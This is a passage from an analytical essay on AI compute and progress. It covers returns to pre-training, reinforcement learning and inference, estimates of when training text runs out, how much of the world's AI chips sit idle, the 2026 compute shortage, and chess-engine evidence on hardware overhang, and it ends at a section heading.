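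Diminishing returns do not explain why progress sped up in 2024, however, since training compute had been growing at much the same pace for years. Two pairs of models suggest that returns to ordinary pre-training had become poor, while a new use of compute produced much larger gains for the amount used. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and scored 11 points more with roughly 25 times the training compute. DeepSeek-R1 came a month after DeepSeek-V3 and scored almost 7 points more, although Epoch AI's rounded estimates put its training compute only about a third higher. R1 also writes much longer answers, so part of its gain comes from extra compute at inference.

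The index can also overstate progress because it does not count what a model costs to run. *The Price of Progress* points out that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. OpenAI's expensive "Pro" versions set several of the record scores since mid-2025. But GPT-5.5 Pro scores only 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, and the standard versions gained about 12 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Pro versions therefore explain little of the trend, though the standard versions may have become more expensive to run too.

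A one-point rise on Epoch AI's index doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness to a user, so usefulness could grow faster or slower than the index, even when the index rises in a straight line. Epoch AI calls its method "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks.

### How much text is left

The derivation assumed that a developer can always find more text. Ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the tokens, and if those tokens don't exist, the developer can only make the model larger. The loss then can't fall below E + B/D^β, however many chips the developer adds.

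Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when training data will run out, and revised their estimate in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and one token for every four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then lowered this total because only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on without much loss of performance, and raised it because training on the same text several times can stretch the supply up to fivefold. This leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

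The largest datasets in 2024 held between 10 and 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run to use the whole stock of text in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run of that size would take about 5e28 FLOP. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. If they used five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out a year earlier, at about 6e27 FLOP.

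That date for using up the stock of text still looks reasonable. If all of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP had gone into compute-optimal pre-training, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the stock. Compute-optimal training on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute. If training compute grows five-fold a year from July 2025, it would reach that level in the middle of 2028. Pre-training now gets a smaller share of the compute, so the real date is probably later. A hardware overhang would use up the text sooner. A sudden eight-fold jump in training compute, which Colossus 2 could provide, would bring the date forward by a little over a year.

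Villalobos and colleagues considered several other sources of human data. Ten million people typing full-time could write 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social media would postpone the limit by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy. They estimated that all the images and video on the web are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, but judged this too little to prevent a bottleneck.

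### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to deal with a shortage of text is to reuse it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much each additional pass over the same text (an epoch) helps. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

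They described the loss of value with a formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass. R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 times the original text, 16 epochs about 10.5 times, and an unlimited number only 16 times. By this formula, a developer with ample compute but a fixed collection of text gets most of the benefit of repeating it within a few dozen epochs.

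Using compute this way is also very inefficient. For a collection of 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came from models with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters, trained for 20 to 60 epochs. The loss fell by more than half, but the training took about 7,000 times as much compute. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code took less compute and doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language.

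Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can become if text is fixed and compute is unlimited, which is the question that matters most for unused hardware. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and began with the standard recipe of more epochs and larger models. Past a certain point, both made the loss worse because the models overfitted, memorising their training text and doing worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does not allow for this rise in loss.

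Kim and colleagues' first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, loss fell smoothly as models grew, and the researchers extended the curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. Next they tried ensembling, which meant training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three small models did better than the estimate for a single infinitely large model.

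| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saving, extrapolated | Data saving, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The data saving is how many times larger the dataset would have to be for the standard recipe to match the result. The losses for the two improved recipes are extrapolated to unlimited compute, so the last column is the most reliable. It describes a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models.

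The ensemble used on the order of 10,000 times the Chinchilla-optimal compute for so little text. Users would not have to run all five models, because distilling them into a single model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues trained one model of 300 million parameters on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Models with lower loss also did better on three question-answering benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average.

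Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, while a single model trained on all 73 billion with an earlier study's settings scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving comes from those settings, which were far from ideal for the smaller dataset. Using smaller batches alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

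The main uncertainty is whether the saving holds at the scale of frontier models. Kim and colleagues found a similar saving when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but a frontier model trains on at least 10,000 times as many. If a five-fold saving carried over, it would postpone the shortage by almost two years, assuming datasets kept growing at their historical rate. Other designs may reduce the need for new text further. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), models that fill in gaps throughout a text can get more out of repeated data than models that predict one token after another.

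### Text that models write themselves

Developers can also use compute to produce new text. They can produce enough of it, since OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year, but making it good enough is harder. Villalobos and colleagues survey experiments in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models lost the variety of human writing and became steadily less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

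Kim and colleagues found that synthetic text can help even when no better model is available to generate it. They used a 300-million-parameter model to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model outperformed the first model and matched the loss of 3.43 that they had estimated for a single model of infinite size. The synthetic text added no new information about the world, so the gain must have come from better use of the original text.

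Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, coding and games. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered the evidence mixed for ordinary prose, where no such check exists. They still expected developers to overcome the shortage of human text, and considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways to do so.

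### Ord on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also needs answers that a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer can use extra compute for this training or to let the model reason for longer over each answer, and neither requires new human text. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that both take a lot of compute for the progress they bring.

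He begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more compute at inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26% to 88%.

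Ord then compares both with pre-training, using the 100-fold increase in compute between GPT generations as his unit. He relies on estimates by Andy Jones and Epoch AI that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to match the gain from 100-fold more training compute.

| Improvement | Pre-training | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | – | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
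| One GPT generation | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

When reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of pre-training, increasing it ten-fold raised the total by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next ten-fold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculates that from there, a gain equivalent to one GPT generation would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. He expected perhaps one more cheap ten-fold increase after GPT-5.

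That would leave inference compute as the remaining source of progress. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model, so progress that depends on longer reasoning makes each use more expensive. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, the preprint version of the essay, concludes that most future gains from this approach will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

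Ord's slopes also suggest that using idle chips to double the compute used for each answer would raise a mid-range AIME score by about nine percentage points. Using them to double the compute for reinforcement learning would raise it by about half as much.

### Replies to Ord and the results of 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does, but disputes both the size of the gap and how long the costs last. The evidence on reinforcement learning is a handful of points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the horizontal-axis numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. The article cites experiments in which a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO, an established method,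 with each multiple of compute. Those runs were far smaller than o1's. But if changing the method can double the slope, the figure of 10,000 describes OpenAI's 2024 methods better than it describes reinforcement learning in general.

The reply on inference is better supported. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about three-fold over eight months. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in cost, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than in practice.

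Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that compute per task can rise because the task is bigger, not only because the model works less efficiently. A person also costs twice as much for a project that takes twice as long, and that isn't a diminishing return. The useful measure is the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If that share stays constant as tasks get longer, progress can continue without models becoming too expensive to use. According to the article, most of the progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but its charts use invented numbers to illustrate the idea. Settling the question would require measuring how the cost per task has grown relative to task length.

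Progress has not slowed since Ord's essay. In October 2025 the highest ECI score was GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. By the following June the highest score had risen by 12 points, which is faster than the trend. This is evidence against a general stall but only weak evidence against Ord's view, since he had allowed for one more jump and expected inference to drive progress after that. The companies don't publish how much of the gain came from larger pre-training, better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

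Epoch AI's scores also support the claim that reaching a fixed level of ability takes much less compute over time. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. It scores 145.0, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set the record in March 2025.

Diminishing returns apply more clearly to each use of compute than to compute as a whole, because developers have so far found a new use when the returns from an old one fell. But this does not make a large reserve of idle chips especially valuable. When reinforcement learning gave its best returns, it needed about a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training, which any leading developer could supply without a reserve. By the time it could use a whole data centre, developers had already made most of the gains that needed little compute.

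## How much AI compute is unused today

One can find the size of that reserve by tracing compute from the sale of a chip to the useful calculations the chip performs. Some compute drops out at every step, but only part of it is idle. Much of it does other work that its owners value, and some is lost in waits too short for anyone to use.

### Chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined rated speed of about 20 million H100s. Nvidia's chips accounted for more than 13 million of that total. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of their successors, Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimates these shipments at 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the true total may be slightly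 higher than estimated.

After a chip is sold, it has to be installed in a server, and the server in a data centre. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips running at any time are those sold up to some months earlier. This gives about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Between 20% and 40% of the chips sold were therefore not yet running, which is two to five times OpenAI's total compute.

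Chips awaiting installation are probably the largest stock of truly idle AI chips, and this stock is mostly a by-product of growth. When the total number of chips triples in a year, as it did in 2025, a three-month installation delay leaves about a quarter of them uninstalled. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Technical faults can also cause delays. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many Blackwell systems for months after buyers had received them.

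Epoch AI doesn't think a much bigger stock of chips is sitting in warehouses, because buyers who can't install their chips will eventually stop ordering more, and Nvidia's sales have kept growing. The total includes some chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference because most of the stock is less than two years old.

### Five developers and everyone else

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. "Use" here means having chips available, since Epoch AI does not model how often they stand idle. The table gives median estimates in H100-equivalents.

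| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

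The medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, four times the total a year earlier. That is 38% of the running stock if 16 million were operating, or 51% if only 12 million were. The 51% is too high, because a longer installation delay would also reduce the number of Google's and Meta's own chips that were running. Allowing for that lowers the share to about 47%. So the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though not by a wide margin if installation is slow.

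OpenAI's figure has a better basis than most because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this capacity excludes power for cooling and covers only the computing equipment. It divides the capacity among chip generations in the same proportions as Nvidia's sales. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, the most common early Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents with the older chips and 1,210 with the newer ones, and OpenAI's probable mix comes to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from the company's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million.

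The other estimates involve more guesswork. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates 46% at Google and 52% at Meta, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds at Google and from a third to four-fifths at Meta.

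Most of the remaining compute is in use. Meta uses large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and it credits them with much of its revenue growth. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Other chips run smaller developers' models, or models for images, biology and robotics. Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

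### Experiments, final runs and customers

AI developers divide their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. In 2025, as the number of paying customers grew, research fell from almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending to about half, or about $8 billion.

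Final training runs take only a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu estimated about a tenth for OpenAI, and they found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. This makes it less likely that the OpenAI estimate reflects a peculiarity of one company in one year.

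| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu calculated the shares for the two Chinese companies by estimating the FLOP behind each released model and converting them into dollars, assuming an MFU of 15–35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The shares are rough, since the same run costs 2.3 times as much at the low end of that MFU range as at the high end. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

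Three companies are too few to show whether final training runs take a larger share of spending at companies that follow the leaders. They might, because followers can skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't.

Final runs' shares would be somewhat larger if measured in FLOP instead of spending. If final runs reached an MFU of 35% and other research reached 20% (both assumed values), final runs' 9.6% share of OpenAI's spending would be about 16% of its research FLOP.

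A developer can also use a larger share of its fleet for one run than an annual average suggests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily that year, it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the summer, so the run may have used between a fifth and a half of its chips. OpenAI has therefore shown that it can put far more than a tenth of its research compute into one model for a few months.

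### What a busy chip achieves

Even during a final training run, a chip usually delivers half its rated speed or less. Meta reported a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, and well-tuned runs usually reach 35–50%. Denain and Wu assume a lower MFU for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. Their main text gives a range of 5–20%, but their appendix says the calculation used 1–10%. Only better software or faster memory and networks can recover the unused capacity, which can't be rented to somebody else.

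Inference shows how the loss arises. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a freely available model with a trillion parameters. The rack first reads a user's whole text at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory again. This takes 0.87 milliseconds whether one user or several hundred share the step. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the total times are

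arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Arithmetic and data movement can overlap, so the slower of the two determines the total time. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving data takes 919, so the arithmetic circuits are busy only 16% of the time, although the rack is serving customers throughout. The two times become equal at about 870 users. With texts of 25,000 tokens, they become equal at only 130 users, because attention needs much more arithmetic on long texts.

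The overlap depends on software that starts reading the next users' texts while the rack is still writing earlier answers. Without it, serving 870 users would take about 2,170 milliseconds instead of 1,300, so the software raises output by two-thirds on the same chips. In another method, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which multiplies output by a further 1.6 to 2. Most big providers probably use this method already, so only those that don't could still gain this much.

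Real systems are slower than these formulas suggest. Epoch AI's model best matched 111 published tests when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The low memory figure also covers time that chips spend communicating with each other. Each percentage applies only while that kind of work is the bottleneck, so neither is an MFU. With these corrections, the rack's estimated output is about 400,000 tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by the 2N rule, processing the input and generating this output takes about a third of the rack's rated 4-bit speed. A full rack can therefore run about as efficiently as a training cluster, but a rack with few users is far less efficient.

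This supports a common criticism of compute forecasts, that rated speed is a poor measure of available compute. A rack of the newer GB300 chips has 50% more rated 4-bit speed than a GB200 rack but moves data from memory no faster, so it generates answers only slightly faster when memory is the bottleneck. Rated speed is even worse for comparing different designs, because it misses much of the advantage of some newer chips that keep all their memory on the processor. Epoch AI calls its H100-equivalents "an imperfect proxy", though it still considers operations per second the most useful single measure. The criticism matters most for estimates of a fleet's size. Rated speed still gives the right growth rate if utilization stays about the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies can check whether utilization is that stable.

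### OpenAI's whole fleet in one run

These numbers make it possible to estimate the largest run that OpenAI could have attempted with everything it had. Suppose that all the chips it used at the end of 2025 trained a single model for 90 days, at 16-bit speed and 35% MFU:

1.74 million × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 4.7e27 FLOP

That is about nine times the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. The interval for OpenAI's fleet implies 3.4e27 to 5.9e27 FLOP. More realistic allocations give much smaller training runs.

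| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1.74 million | 4.7e27 | 9.4 times |
| Research half of the fleet | 870,000 | 2.3e27 | 4.7 times |
| Usual share for final runs (9.6% of research) | 84,000 | 2.2e26 | 0.45 times |

The first row is an upper bound for a run of this length and number format, and OpenAI could not have come close to it. The company would have had to stop serving around a billion users and halt every experiment, including those it uses to decide how to train the model. Its chips are also spread over many data centres owned by Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Few of these sites have the fast links between them that a single run needs, and a run over slower links would not reach 35% MFU. The fleet also mixes older and newer chips, which are hard to synchronise.

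Training with 8-bit numbers would double every figure in the table, and a longer training run would increase them further. But the second row is the right starting point for estimating how much OpenAI could have increased its training compute at short notice, and even that row assumes that the research chips can all work together.

### How fast chips could change jobs

How quickly a developer could add compute to a training run depends on what the chips are doing now. Nobody has measured most of these delays, so the following are rough judgements, except for the installation time.

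| Where the compute is | What a developer would need | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold but not running | Space, power and installation | Weeks to six months |
| Waiting time in busy chips | Better software | Months, in small steps |
| The developer's experiments | A decision, and a fast enough network | Days to weeks |
| Chips serving its customers | The same, and willingness to lose revenue | Days to weeks |
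| Chips serving other companies | A new lease, or the end of an old one | Months to years |
| Runs halted by choice | A decision to resume | Days |

Developers can easily move chips out of experiments, but they will then have fewer tested ideas to use in their next model. How much this harms that model depends on how much experiments contribute to better algorithms, which researchers dispute.

Some AI chips are free for part of each day because customer demand varies. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that inference peaks while people are awake, whereas training runs around the clock. A developer with enough chips for peak demand therefore has spare chips at night. It can use them for work that tolerates interruption, such as generating synthetic data, but not easily for a large training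 run that needs the same chips for months.

Large fleets can move to a new user within a few months if the price is high enough. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has the capacity of about 280,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's own AI laboratory had used both sites until then. Google could also reassign chips to DeepMind. At the end of 2025 it was running about 1.8 million H100-equivalents for other purposes, slightly more than OpenAI's entire fleet, but giving DeepMind all of them would damage the businesses that pay for DeepMind.

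Companies sometimes halt training runs on purpose, even though they have the hardware and money to continue. OpenAI halted some of its training in August and September 2026 over safety concerns. It could still use the chips to serve customers or do other research. Forecasters who rely on chip counts will miss such a pause and overestimate the company's progress.

### The claim that most enterprise GPUs sit idle

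An often-repeated claim seems to contradict the view that chips are busy. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, a TechRadar opinion piece, says companies hoard GPUs they hardly use while start-ups can't get any. Its author works for io.net, which runs a network for renting out spare GPUs.

Cast AI (2026), a company that sells software for cutting cloud costs, measured machine use in tens of thousands of clusters at Amazon, Google and Microsoft and found that average GPU utilization was 5%. The clusters run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning work to servers. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the number of clusters as 23,000. Cast AI's president restated the result in a company press release as "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing".

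These are direct measurements, so they are better evidence than a survey. But Cast AI took them from its customers before they switched on its product, and organisations that look for such a product probably waste more than most. An average across clusters may also give a company with four GPUs as much weight as one with four thousand. And utilization of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of the chips are never used. Cast AI found large swings within each day, which suggests that companies buy enough chips for their busiest hour. In one of the best cases, a cluster of 136 H200s (H100s with more memory) averaged 49%.

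So the claim holds for a sample of ordinary companies that rent GPUs in the cloud. TechRadar extends it to OpenAI and other large developers, but the Cast AI data do not support this. The share of the world's AI compute that sits in clusters like these is also unknown. If it is large, an enormous amount of money is being wasted, but the unused compute is scattered over thousands of small clusters that could not join in a frontier training run. At most, they could take over some inference and free better chips elsewhere.

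Cast AI says companies keep paying for idle chips because they fear they won't get the capacity back if they give it up. This hoarding makes chips scarcer for everyone else, which gives others a reason to hoard too. On this account, many chips can sit idle during a shortage.

### The shortage of 2026

The shortage became visible to ordinary users in the spring. Scientific American reports that in late March some of Anthropic's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. The company made usage at peak times count more heavily toward the limits and stopped some outside programs from using its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video service, while the number of developers using its coding assistant rose to four million a week. Heim thinks companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let every customer keep some access.

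Rental prices for chips rose too. Amazon raised the price of reserved H200s by 15% in January 2026, which Cast AI describes as the first increase in GPU prices since Amazon began renting out servers in 2006. By May, hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% for the year, according to Epoch AI. Some later deals were priced much higher. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, that is around three times the price of long rentals in August 2025. The length of the lease or the services included in it may explain part of the difference.

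Estimates of total supply and demand are less clear than the prices. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000, and only 500 million with inputs of 128,000, a length that coding agents often reach. By one count, all AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI concludes that the chips could have met this demand for short and medium-length inputs.

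The theoretical surplus may be even larger. If the count includes the text that users send, as a similar figure from Google very likely does, most of the 5 billion tokens a second are input, which takes much less chip time per token than output. At a ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, only about 560 million tokens a second would be output, and the chips could have generated 36 times as many.

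But customers were already running into limits, so most of this surplus can't have been available to them. The calculation assumes every Blackwell chip is used for inference, although OpenAI uses half its compute for research. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and the same chips produce fewer tokens when running a larger model. Demand also peaks in working hours and increasingly comes from coding, where texts are long. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as staff at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what all the Blackwell chips could supply when processing the longest texts.

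Demand is also growing much faster than capacity. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has risen about tenfold a year, while the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples each year, which would use up a twofold surplus in eight months and a 36-fold surplus in a little over three years.

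The ten-fold figure, however, counts the tokens that providers served rather than total demand. Providers could serve ten times as many tokens on 3.4 times the capacity only because they had spare capacity, moved users to smaller models or improved their software. Once the spare capacity is used up, the number of tokens served can grow only as fast as hardware and efficiency allow, and the remaining demand leads to higher prices and tighter limits, as happened in 2026. Those changes, together with the rents that SpaceX obtained, make it unlikely that frontier developers had much modern hardware idle that year.

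### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a simple illustration of how long the leading developers can go on taking a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

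The share doubles from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If other developers grow as fast, the room to grow runs out sooner. The five developers in the table above together began with about 38%, and at the same rates they would use every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2029.

You calls the illustration naive, and other users would certainly not give up their last chips. But its growth rates are close to recent ones. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and newer chips deliver more compute per dollar. Anthropic was growing even faster. It planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

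Part of the recent growth in the leaders' compute is therefore temporary. On a logarithmic scale, about a fifth of a four-fold annual increase comes from their rising share of the world's chips, and the rest comes from growth in the total stock.

Once that share stops rising, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep up four-fold growth, even allowing for better chips. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output, so You thinks it could continue to grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. He expects progress to continue once investment growth slows, because even with constant spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

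## Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

If the stock of chips stopped growing, the rest of the progress would have to come from better algorithms. How fast it came would depend on how much those algorithms rely on compute. An algorithm may work well only on a large machine, in which case it would have been little use ten years earlier. Researchers may also need large machines to discover an algorithm or to check that it works.

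### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess is a good test of whether a modern algorithm would have worked on old hardware, because chess programs have decades of published ratings. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with 30 processors, 480 special-purpose chess chips and fairly simple algorithms. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how small a computer could have done the same with better software.

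The experiment used Stockfish 8, a leading classical chess program, which searches through possible moves without a neural network. hippke slowed it down by limiting the number of positions it could examine, then had it play 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. hippke used the results to rate the program at each speed, and used old benchmarks to find the year in which computers reached that speed.

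Kasparov's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was about 2850. Stockfish reached that level at 68 million instructions per second, and a 1994 desktop processor, the 100 MHz Intel 486, ran 70 million. With Stockfish, an ordinary computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. The gap between Stockfish and the programs of the time peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The gap was narrower on the oldest machines, because no algorithm can do much at such low speeds.

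### Software written for bigger computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that programmers design for the machines they have. A new program may therefore beat an old one partly because it is better at any speed and partly because its design suits fast computers, and a single comparison can't separate the two effects.

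He proposed two matches between an old and a new program. In one, the new program runs on the old machine with less and less compute until it barely beats the old program. In the other, the old program runs on the new machine with more and more compute until it catches up. If the new program needed 1% of the old machine's compute, but the old program needed 10,000 times the new machine's compute, the pure improvement would be 100-fold and the rest would be adaptation to the new hardware. He offered up to $10,000 for a careful version of the experiment.

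hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). A program from the 1990s, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. hippke therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to draw level. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. That makes five doublings from software and three from hardware, so algorithms supplied 63% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. hippke's own estimate, in rating points, is 50–70%. The games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the result might differ for slower ones.

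The two experiments used different programs and different periods, so they do not isolate adaptation as Christiano wanted. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte et al., 2020) came closer. It found that modern logic-puzzle solvers on 1999 computers roughly matched old solvers on modern computers, so much of the improvement in those solvers would have been useful two decades earlier.

### Why learned systems differ

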